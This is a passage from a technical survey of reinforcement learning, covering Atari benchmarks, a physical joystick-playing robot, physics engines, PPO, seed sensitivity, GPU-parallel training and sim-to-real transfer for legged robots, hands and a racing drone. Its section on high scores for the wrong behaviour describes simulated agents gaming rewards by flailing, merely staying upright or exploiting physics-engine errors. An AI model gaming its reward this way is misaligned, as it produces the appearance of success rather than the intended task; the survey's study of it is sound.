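There are also reasons to be cautious about Atari 100k results. The emulator runs without sticky actions, so agents may exploit its predictability. The scores are noisy because a run contains few complete games. A full game of Pitfall! takes 20 minutes, so the whole budget covers fewer than six. Some of the new agents also compute far too slowly to play in real time. They need less experience because they do more calculation on each frame, which is worthwhile in an emulator that can pause between frames but may not be on a robot.

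Kapturowski and colleagues also object that allowing so little practice gives researchers an incentive to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find. It is unclear whether anyone could learn some of the other games from scratch in that time. Good results on Atari 100k therefore don't imply that the agent could learn Montezuma's Revenge with more practice.

Comparing two hours of practice by a person with two hours by an agent isn't entirely fair either. As Kumaran and Hassabis point out, a person who sits down to play Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. Carmack makes a similar point about the field's standard 200 million frames, which amount to more than a month of continuous play. An agent that needs that long looks unimpressive next to a student who learns the game in an hour, but much better next to a baby that has just opened its eyes.

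If that explanation is right, an agent that has mastered dozens of games should learn the next one faster. Carmack writes in his notes that this mostly doesn't happen. He cites Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many tasks at once, which learned a new game more slowly than a network starting from scratch. An agent that learns one game after another also forgets the earlier ones. It plays almost at random when it returns to an old game, although it relearns the game faster than it learned it the first time.

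*Research Directions*, the slides from Keen Technologies' talk, proposes a successor to Atari 100k that would measure this. An agent would go through a set of perhaps eight games three times, playing each game for 400,000 frames per round, and only the last round would count. The total is 9.6 million frames, close to the 10.4 million of Atari 100k, but an agent that forgets would do badly. Sticky actions would be on, and the agent would not be told which game it was playing. Carmack's minimum for success is to outscore BBF trained from scratch on each game, so BBF was still the agent to beat in 2025.

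### A robot at the joystick

Every score so far comes from an emulator that pauses while the agent chooses an action. Carmack objects that this treats Atari like a board game, and his company built a robot to find out what happens when the game keeps running. In the 2025 version, a camera filmed the screen of an Atari 2600+, a modern console that runs the old games through an emulator. A laptop selected the actions, and three small motors moved a real joystick.

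The hardest part was getting the score to the agent. An emulator reports it directly, but the robot had to read digits from a camera image, and some games hide the score for much of the time. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that avoids this problem. It replaces the console with a small computer running the Arcade Learning Environment, which displays the reward beside the game as a pattern of black and white squares that the camera can read easily. The system still uses an ordinary joystick and costs less than $1,000 to build.

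The team measured the delay by displaying a command on the screen and timing how long the joystick took to register the right action. The delay averaged about 165 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. At 60 frames a second, the game advances about ten frames before the agent's response takes effect.

Older methods related to DQN cope fairly well with a delay between actions and their effects. When Keen Technologies added one in simulation, these methods' scores dropped gradually, sooner in Breakout than in Ms. Pac-Man, but the scores of many leading agents collapsed. The slides single out agents that learn by predicting what will follow from the action they have just taken, including those with world models. If such an agent presses left under a ten-frame delay, the next image shows the effect of an earlier action, so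 the agent learns a false connection between what it did and what happened.

The slides give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown. The explanation is still plausible, and Google's robotics researchers had seen a similar failure when they delayed the actions of simulated robots. Programmers can recover much of the performance by telling the agent exactly how long the delay is. Carmack thinks this sidesteps the problem, because a real joystick's delay varies with where the stick is and where it has to go. A moving stick can also trigger actions the agent never chose.

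For their own experiments, Javed and colleagues used a method close to DQN, with a replay memory and a target network. They also gave the network a running summary of the agent's recent actions, which helps when those actions haven't yet taken effect. The robot trained on six games, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, with at least four runs per game and five and a half hours per run. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved at every game, and the results were consistent across runs.

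Five and a half hours is about three times the Atari 100k budget, so learning on a physical device doesn't have to take months. But these results can't be compared with Rainbow's on the human-normalised scale, because Javed and colleagues report average reward per step instead of game scores, and Space Invaders wasn't one of the six games. In 2025 the slides said only that human-level performance "looks feasible".

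In the most informative experiment, the team trained policies for six hours on one robot, then ran them on that robot and a second one of identical design. In all six games, the policies did worse on the second robot because of tiny differences between the two machines. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, the team let the agent keep learning after the switch, and its performance improved again.

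## Training simulated bodies to move in three-dimensional physics

DQN chooses among at most 18 joystick actions. A simulated humanoid typically has about 20 joints, and its policy must set a torque, or turning force, for each one on every step. DQN can't do this without modification because it takes the maximum of its estimates over all possible actions, both when it acts and when it computes its training targets.

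With 18 actions, taking the maximum means comparing 18 numbers. Torques are continuous, so their possible values can't all be listed and compared. A programmer could allow only five settings per joint, but a body with 20 joints would then have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, and the network would need an output for each. The program could instead search for the best torques at every step, but Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues judged this too slow with a large network in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

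The usual solution is to train a network to output the torques directly. The network needs a lot of practice, which a physics engine can supply.

### One step of a physics engine

Lillicrap and colleagues used MuJoCo, an engine whose name stands for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". MuJoCo describes a body by its joint angles and their rates of change, so a shin can't come off its thigh. Each time step often lasts about 1/200 of a second. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GS-Playground*, write the central equation for their own engine roughly as follows:

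M(v⁺ − v) = h(τ − c) + Jₑᵀλₑ + Jₙᵀλₙ

The left side is mass times the change in velocity. On the right, h is the time step, τ is the applied forces, such as motor torques and gravity, and c corrects for rotation. The λ terms are impulses, or forces multiplied by time. The λₑ impulses enforce conditions that always hold, such as keeping a loop of rods closed, while the λₙ impulses act only at a limit, such as when a foot reaches the floor. The J matrices convert each impulse into its effect on the joints.

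On each step, the physics engine adds up the applied forces, finds which shapes are touching, solves for the impulses and updates the velocities. It then moves each part by its new velocity times the time step, h, a calculation called integration.

Suppose a 2 kg block rests on the floor and a simulation step lasts 0.005 seconds. Gravity alone would give the block a downward speed of 9.81 × 0.005 = 0.049 metres per second, so the floor has to supply an upward impulse of 2 × 0.049 = 0.098 newton-seconds to keep it still. If something lifts the block off the floor, the impulse drops to zero, because the floor can only push. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can supply a sideways impulse of up to half the upward one, or 0.049 newton-seconds, and a harder sideways push makes the block slide.

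A single contact is easy to solve, but a humanoid standing on two feet has several, and a push at one changes the load on the others. It is also unclear in advance which points will stick, slip or lift off, so the engine starts from an estimate and corrects it repeatedly. For stacked objects, Jia and colleagues typically needed more than 50 rounds of correction, or fewer than 10 when they started from the previous step's solution. Contact forces also begin abruptly. A foot that lands slightly early suddenly meets a large force, so a small error in its position can soon become a large error in the movement.

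MuJoCo makes contact easier to simulate by treating it as slightly soft. Bodies can overlap a little, and the engine pushes them apart, which gives a smoother problem that computers can solve quickly. Jia and colleagues object that soft contacts look "spongy" and that heavy objects may slowly drift when they should be still. They are promoting a rival engine, but they acknowledge that its harder contacts also have a drawback, because forces change less smoothly. Engines of this kind also usually treat body parts as rigid and contact as a set of points, whereas a real rubber sole bends and presses on an area.

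### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy for continuous control usually outputs two numbers per joint, an average torque and a spread, and the program draws the actual torque at random from that range. A humanoid with 20 joints needs only 40 outputs. Policy-gradient methods run this policy for a while, then adjust the network to make the actions that turned out well more likely:

g = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) × A ]

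Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A second network, called the critic, provides the expectation by estimating the future reward from each situation. If the critic estimates 10 and the rewards add up to 12, the advantage is +2. The design is called actor-critic, with the policy as the actor, and it doesn't take a maximum over actions.

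Its weakness is that a large update can ruin the policy. The data only show how the old policy's actions worked out. If an update changes the policy so much that the body falls over at once, the next batch of data consists mostly of falls. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple safeguard at the company OpenAI. Their method, PPO, maximises this objective:

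L = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ) ]

The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and clip keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. (For continuous torques, the program uses probability densities, but the calculation is the same.)

For example, one knee torque might have an old density of 0.20 and an advantage of +2, with ε = 0.2. If training raises the density to 0.22, ρ is 1.1 and the objective is 2.2. If training raises it to 0.30, ρ is 1.5 and the unclipped term is 3.0, but the objective uses the smaller clipped term, 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective for this action reaches 2.4 at a density of 0.24, and raising the density further does not increase it.

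Taking the minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the advantage is −2 but the density has risen to 0.30, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. The objective uses −3.0, so training still pushes the density back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the safeguard on seven simulated tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit on the updates. The average was negative because of one task, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, where training without the limit scored far below random movement. Alternatives that penalised large changes instead of clipping them scored between 0.62 and 0.74. These results are strong evidence for limiting the updates, but weaker evidence for clipping in particular, because each task had only three training runs per setting.

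Three related methods solved different problems:

- DDPG, the method of Lillicrap and colleagues, kept DQN's replay memory and target network but replaced the maximum over actions with an actor that learns to output torques with high estimated value.
- TRPO, from 2015, prevented ruinous updates by putting a strict limit on how far the policy could change, at the cost of a more complicated calculation that PPO later simplified.
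- SAC, or soft actor-critic, reduced the need for fresh experience and careful tuning by reusing old data and rewarding the policy for keeping its actions varied.

SAC was designed to learn from less data and with less tuning. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) explains that these needs matter most on physical machines. PPO needs more practice than SAC because it discards its data after a few passes, but that is often a good trade in a fast simulator.

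*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) describes Sampled MuZero, a planning agent that considers only a sample of the possible actions. Like outputting an action directly, this avoids DQN's step of finding the highest-valued action among all possible actions. Sampled MuZero learned to control a humanoid with 21 action dimensions from images alone.

### Obstacle courses and a shared test

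By 2017 these methods could produce striking movement. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) used a version of PPO at DeepMind to train three bodies in MuJoCo: a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid with 21 powered joints. They trained on courses with hurdles, gaps, walls, uneven ground and platforms, and the program generated a new course for every attempt. The reward was mainly for forward speed.

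The flat walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the reward had no term for either movement. The four-legged body learned to climb some obstacles and go around others. Varied courses were important because a body has to clear an obstacle by chance before training can reinforce the movement, and that almost never happens on a course with only tall hurdles. In a test with the walker, the policy improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually than on courses that mixed low and high ones.

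The policies had more help than the videos suggest. They received joint angles and a map of terrain heights instead of camera images, and the planar walker's map extended 8 metres ahead. The reward also included terms for posture, effort or staying upright, depending on the body, and the humanoid's attempt ended if its head came too close to the ground or to its feet. These design choices are ordinary, but they mean the behaviour didn't come from rewarding forward speed alone.

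To compare methods, researchers needed common tasks and a common scale. Lillicrap and colleagues had compared DDPG with a planning program that had full access to the physics, on a scale where random actions scored 0 and the planner scored 1. Some DDPG policies beat the planner. DeepMind then released *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a set of MuJoCo tasks that range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps and earns at most one point per step, so every score lies between 0 and 1,000. Averages across tasks are therefore easier to interpret than averages of Atari scores, and they don't depend on a human tester's ability.

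Researchers didn't always use this. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that most of the publications it examined gave no training curve for average or median performance on the suite. The suite has also become easier for newer methods. *V-Simba* (2026) still uses 18 of its tasks but leaves out the easy group because those tasks are no longer very hard.

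### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A simulated body can earn a good score without doing what its designer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Swimmer, a task in which a chain of segments should swim through a fluid. A policy can curl the body up and flail without really swimming, and still score about 130. PPO averaged 107 on this task and DDPG 31, so the flailing policy would look better than both in a table of results. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of trained policies alongside the scores.

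In Hopper, a one-legged body is meant to hop forward, but it also earns a bonus for every time step it stays upright. With DDPG, it often learned only to stay upright until the attempt ended. A designer can lower the bonus, but without it the body may never stay upright long enough to learn to hop. Heess and colleagues had similar trouble with their humanoid, which tended to exploit loopholes in the task and sometimes moved in ways they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory".

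A simulated body can also earn reward by exploiting errors in the physics. Suppose a foot sinks slightly into a soft floor and the engine pushes it out a little faster than it went in. Each contact then adds energy that a real floor would not supply. If the reward is for speed, training may reinforce stamping that triggers the error, and the learning curve will rise as it would for a real improvement. Shorter time steps and caps on force and speed reduce such errors, but shorter steps slow the simulation.

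### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and the random part of the agent's actions, so two training runs that differ only in their seed can have different outcomes.

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. The curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. This shows that comparisons based on five runs can mislead, but not that most would, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues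 reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

The same experiments give 95% confidence intervals, which make the problem easier to see:

| Task | DDPG | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 214 (141 to 287) | 107 (101 to 118) |

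DDPG is the best of the three on HalfCheetah but the worst on Hopper and Swimmer, so a paper that reported only HalfCheetah would wrongly suggest that DDPG is the best overall. On HalfCheetah, the intervals for DDPG and PPO overlap even though their averages differ by nearly 2,000 points.

Details that papers often leave out had effects just as large. Three published implementations of TRPO, run with the same network size on HalfCheetah, averaged 205, 834 and 1,939 points. With one implementation of PPO, enlarging the policy network from two layers of 64 units each to two layers of 400 and 300 units cut the Hopper score from 2,790 to 61. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one because its developers compared it with a poor version of the old one.

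This sensitivity to the random seed remains even when the simulator is perfectly repeatable. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that on a hovering task, the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. Repeatability lets other researchers reproduce a particular run, but they need to test more seeds to learn whether the method usually works.

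### Thousands of bodies on one graphics processor

Each additional random seed requires another training run, which in the 2010s could take days. The computer's main processor (CPU) usually handled the physics and rewards while a graphics processor (GPU) ran the neural network, so data had to move between them at every step. Even a 64-core CPU could run only about 128 simulations at once.

*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes NVIDIA software that runs the physics, rewards and neural network on one GPU. A GPU does many thousands of small calculations at once, so it can simulate thousands of copies of the same body in parallel. The team repeated an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a simulated hand turns a cube. OpenAI had used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours, while Isaac Gym reached similar performance in about an hour on one newer GPU. For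 a network with memory, the time fell from 17 hours to about six. The hardware savings are large, but the speed-ups are smaller than the hundredfold to thousandfold that the paper advertises for training in general.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes using Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. The team trained 4,096 simulated copies in parallel with PPO. Copies that crossed their patch of ground moved to a harder one, while those that covered less than half the required distance moved to an easier one. Step heights increased with difficulty from 5 to 20 centimetres. Training took under 20 minutes. In simulation, the policy climbed 20-centimetre stairs nearly 100% of the time, and the team also ran it on a real ANYmal.

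Each of the 4,096 copies took 24 steps between updates, and there were 1,500 updates, for a total of about 147 million steps. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is 34 days of practice, completed at least 2,400 times faster than real time. Almost all the speed came from the number of copies, since each one practised for only 36,000 steps, or 12 minutes, and may have run more slowly than a real robot.

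The table compares this with two simpler bodies from Makoviychuk and colleagues. The simulated times for those two bodies are estimates based on the reported steps per second and 60 control steps per simulated second.

| Task | Clock time | Simulated time, all 4,096 copies | Simulated time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "Ant" learns to run | 20 seconds | About 2 days | 44 seconds |
| Humanoid learns to run | 4 minutes | About 9 days | 3 minutes |
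| ANYmal learns to cross rough terrain | Under 20 minutes | 34 days | 12 minutes |

The "minutes" in "Learning to walk in minutes" are therefore clock time, during which ANYmal got 34 days of simulated practice. DQN had a similar amount in 2015, almost 39 days of play per Atari game, but the tasks are too different to compare sample efficiency directly.

Adding copies also stops helping at some point. If the amount of data per update stays the same, more copies means fewer steps for each one between updates. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each copy took fewer than about 25 consecutive steps, or half a second, because the consequences of an action often come later than that. Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of copies up to about 4,000, then more slowly.

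Simulating contact still took a lot of computation. Rudin and colleagues kept only the collision shapes they needed, such as feet, knees and shanks, and spread the robots out because the engine detected contacts between them even though it ignored those contacts. Simulation took about twice as long in the first minutes as at the end, when the robots were no longer crowded together and constantly falling.

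Even with fast training, the team had to use judgement in designing the reward, which had nine terms. Some early policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the team had to adjust the terms' weights. To get Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot. Such changes are much easier to test when each attempt takes 20 minutes. Earlier policies that used terrain measurements had taken 82 to 120 hours to train, though Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that one of them was more robust than theirs.

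### The main simulators in 2026

NVIDIA has replaced Isaac Gym with *Isaac Lab* (2025), a broader framework for robot learning. The main MuJoCo-based alternative is MuJoCo Playground, which Zakka and colleagues used to train the simulated G1. Playground also includes GPU versions of the Control Suite tasks, and *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) tested a new algorithm on 20 of them.

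The two lines of software are now converging. Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA jointly developed Newton, a GPU physics engine, and the Linux Foundation (2025) announced in September 2025 that it would host the project. Newton's main component for rigid bodies is MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of MuJoCo. Other components handle cables, cloth and loose ground, and one contact model spreads pressure over an area instead of concentrating it at a few points.

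Version 1.0 followed in 2026. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* reports that MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times faster than MJX, an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo, on locomotion and 475 times faster on handling objects. These are NVIDIA's own figures for one of its high-end GPUs. They cover only the physics simulation, which is one part of training. If physics takes 80% of the training time, even an infinitely fast engine would make training only five times faster.

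By September 2026 Isaac Lab 3.0 had reached its first release candidate, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0* explains that it can run the same task on Newton or on PhysX, NVIDIA's older engine. Running a policy on both is a useful check, because a trick that depends on an error in one engine will often fail in the other. The check won't catch a mistake in the robot's description file, such as the wrong mass for a leg, because both engines will simulate the robot with that mistake.

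## Moving a policy from simulation to a real robot

A policy that works in two physics engines can still fail on the real robot. The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to real hardware. Its size depends on the robot, the task and what the simulator leaves out.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The simplest errors in a simulator are wrong values for physical quantities such as mass and friction. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues took the masses of the ANYmal robot's parts from its design files and expected errors of up to about 20%, because the files left out cables and electronics. Friction is harder to get right because it also depends on the floor or object the robot touches.

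Motors cause larger problems. A basic simulator immediately applies whatever torque the policy requests, but a real motor takes time to respond, and its gears, springs and control software all change the torque it delivers. Each layer of hardware and software between the policy and the joint adds further delay. A policy trained without these delays may keep correcting an error after it has already sent the right correction, which can make the limbs shake.

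A robot also has to estimate positions and speeds from sensors that can be hard to simulate. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a policy to control a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. They left the touch sensors out of the policy's input because the sensors' readings depended on air pressure and temperature as well as on touch. The simulation also modeled contact inaccurately, because its fingertips were rigid and it left out the screw holes where the edge of an object sometimes got stuck on the real hand.

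Policies that use cameras must also cope with differences in appearance between simulation and the real world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on simulated images to estimate which way a cube was facing. When the simulated scenes all looked the same, the network's average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing. Varying the colours, lighting and camera positions raised the error on simulated images to 6.5 degrees but reduced the error on real ones to 7.8 degrees.

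### Measuring the machine and modelling its motors

Engineers can make the simulator more accurate or make the policy tolerate the simulator's errors. Most projects do some of each, because improving the simulator takes a lot of work and is often impossible, and a more tolerant policy can perform worse.

Researchers usually start by measuring the robot. For *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), Marangola, Bronars and colleagues swung the joints of a real arm back and forth at changing frequencies and recorded the movement. They replayed the same commands in simulation, and an optimiser adjusted the simulated motors' gains, inertia and friction until the two movements matched as closely as possible. They also measured the camera's lens and position so that simulated objects would appear in the right place and at the right size.

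ANYmal's motors are harder to describe with equations because each of its 12 joints contains a spring. An earlier model had nearly a hundred parameters, so Hwangbo and colleagues trained a small neural network instead. They moved the robot's feet up and down at varying speeds, pushed the robot by hand, and recorded every joint 400 times a second. This produced more than a million samples in under four minutes. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from its speed and position error now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago. This short history lets it account for delays and for parts of the motor's state that the robot can't measure. On data held back from training, its typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

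The team put this network inside the physics simulation and trained walking policies there. Training never took more than 11 hours on one desktop computer. To account for the remaining uncertainty, they trained them on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions.

They also trained policies with the ideal motor and with an equation-based model they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling. The policy trained with the learned motor model followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so the comparison is unusually clear evidence about one cause of the gap.

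A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the real robot, whose previous record was 1.2. After the team relaxed a limit on joint speed, a third policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, including one that was almost upside down.

Later projects took ANYmal onto harder terrain. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues trained it to climb stairs. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a system that switches between learned skills on an obstacle course. The real robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high, at times using all the torque its motors could supply.

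Researchers can also avoid matching the simulated motors to the real ones. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an arm press a cable into a clip. At each step, a simulator running alongside the robot carries out the policy's action, and the real arm then moves to the resulting joint angles. The arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. When the team instead tuned the simulated motors to match and added a penalty for collisions, the arm succeeded in 10 of 20, even though the remaining mismatch averaged only half a degree per joint. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The arm also has to stop and start at every step, so the method doesn't suit running or flying.

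### Training in many simulators at once

Some properties stay uncertain after measurement, and others change as the robot wears or the floor gets wet. Domain randomisation deals with this by training one policy in many versions of the simulator. Let ξ be one set of simulator settings, such as masses, friction and delay, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the program draws them. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

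J(π) = E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, ξ ) ]

The inner average is the discounted reward the policy collects in one version of the simulator, and the outer average is over all the versions. In practice, the program draws new simulator settings at the start of each attempt and otherwise trains as usual, for example with PPO. If the settings cover a wide enough range, the real robot should behave like one more version of the simulator.

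Training on too wide a range of simulated conditions makes the policy cautious. Suppose the simulated floor is equally likely to be rough or slippery. A fast gait scores 10 on the rough floor and 0 on the slippery one, because the robot falls, while a careful gait scores 6 on both. The averages are 5 and 6, so training favours the careful gait. If the real floor is rough, the robot gives up 4 points to guard against a slippery floor it never meets. A policy that could tell the floors apart after a few steps would average nearly 8, which is a good reason to give the policy a memory.

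Andrychowicz and colleagues used such a policy for OpenAI's robot hand, which had to turn a block in its palm to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets. In simulation, the team varied masses from half to one and a half times their nominal values, and friction by up to 30% in either direction. They also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes.

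The median result was 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand, when a motion-capture system tracked the block. Because trials stopped at 50, the true gap is larger than these numbers suggest. With ordinary cameras tracking the block, the medians were 33 and 11.5. The team then trained policies without some of the variation and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Variation during training | Median turns | Worst and best trial |
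|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
| No variation in masses, friction and other physics | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None | 0 | 0 and 6 |

Ten trials are few, but the difference between 13 and 0 is too large to be due to chance. The effect of sensor noise is less certain here because motion capture is very precise. With cameras, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

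Memory also helped. A policy without it achieved a median of 3.5 turns. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its network's internal state was enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

With all this variation, the simulated hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice (50 hours of clock time) to perform the task as well as it did after about three years (1.5 hours) without the variation.

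### The Rubik's cube

OpenAI's team spent months choosing the 2018 ranges by hand, but the ranges did not stay valid for long. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy a year later, after changes to the hand and the simulation, its median fell from 13 turns to 2.

The team replaced the manual choice of ranges with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulator and widens the ranges as the policy improves. Starting narrow also saves training time, because new policies learned more slowly when the team trained them with wider fixed ranges. With equal training time on the block task, the automatic method reached a median of 11.5 turns on the real hand, while the manually chosen ranges reached 1. A much longer run of the automatic method reached 42. Researchers still use the method. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), for example, uses it to widen the ranges for another hand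 that turns a cube.

In the Rubik's cube demonstration, an ordinary computer program called the Kociemba solver worked out which faces to turn. The learned policy carried out those moves with the robot's fingers, either rotating the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The result is therefore evidence about dexterity, but not about learning to solve puzzles.

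For the test, the hand had to complete 43 moves in a row. The team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it but easier to set up. Each row of the table covers ten trials. Electronics inside the sensor cube reported the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position.

| Training ranges | Source of face angles | Average moves | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
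|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Sensor cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, equal training | Sensor cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months of training | Sensor cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months of training | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, and the hand never finished the sequence with cameras alone. Individual moves were far more reliable. If every move had the same chance of success, completing 43 in a row 20% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per move. The sequence was also close to the hardest possible, since almost every scrambled cube needs fewer rotations.

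### A racing drone that trained on its own errors

The developers of Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, knew where it would race, so they could measure the simulator's errors on that track and did not need to randomise its physics. They first trained a policy in simulation for 50 minutes, then flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

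The team used the recording to correct the simulator in two ways. First, for any new situation, the program took the five most similar recorded moments, averaged the differences between the drone's real and simulated acceleration, and added the result to the simulated acceleration. Second, the program added errors to the drone's estimate of its position, which drifts at high speed because the camera image blurs. These errors vary from flight to flight, so the program modeled their statistical pattern and drew random examples from it. The team then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator.

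In the races, Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, including most of its races against each one, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Swift therefore raced at champion level, but 25 races are too few to show that it was better than the champions. If two pilots were equally good, each would have about a one-in-five chance of winning at least 15 of 25 races.

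In the contest, Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, but its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. Swift had a map of the gates but no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. A change in lighting could make it fail, and its training did not cover recovery after a crash.

In simulated tests that included the measured errors, a policy trained with domain randomisation could not complete one lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only their system, Swift, had used real flight data. Swift's corrections also depend on the drone and the track. Measured corrections therefore make most sense where engineers can collect data in advance, and randomisation where they can't.

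### Teachers, students and cameras

During training, a simulator can supply information that the real robot will never have, such as the exact position and speed of every object. Teacher-student training uses this information in two stages. First, RL trains a teacher policy that receives it. Then a student policy, which receives only the robot's own sensor data, learns to copy the teacher.

In a common version, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher supplies the action it would take in each situation. Training maximises E[ log π_S(a_T | o) ], where π_S(a_T | o) is the probability that the student takes the teacher's action a_T given observation o. Because the data include the situations that follow the student's own mistakes, its errors compound less than those of a policy that copies fixed recordings.

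The approach is popular because learning directly from images is slow. The network has to learn to interpret the picture and to move at the same time, and a teacher shows it how to move. But the teacher may act on something the student can't detect. If an object is hidden on either the left or the right, the teacher reaches straight for it, while a student that copies the teacher's average action may reach for the middle. A policy trained on reward could learn to look for the object before reaching.

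Marangola and colleagues compared teacher-student training with RL directly from camera images. To reduce the compute the direct method needed, they used an existing vision network trained on real photographs, left its weights unchanged, and rendered plain images instead of photorealistic scenes. Both methods used the same policy design and amount of compute. The table gives success rates on a single arm, with 20 or 30 real trials per task.

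| Task | Direct RL: simulation | Direct RL: real | Teacher-student: simulation | Teacher-student: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm of clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |

On the two harder tasks, the methods performed similarly in simulation but very differently on the real arm. These results are from the best of three training runs per method, so a typical run would probably do worse. The choice of vision network mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Two alternative networks reached about 73% on the peg task in simulation but only 3% and 10% on the real arm.

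A safer way to use the extra information is to give it only to the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. The robot runs without the critic, so the policy never depends on data it won't have. OpenAI's hand, Swift and the directly trained arm all used this design.

### Continuing to train on the robot

The last step is to let the policy keep learning on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs with an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled racing car that has to park. The paper reports that simply continuing to train can destroy what the policy learned in simulation.

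The critic's estimates fit the simulator, so on the real robot they are too high for some actions. Training shifts the policy towards those actions, which lead to unfamiliar situations where the estimates are even worse.

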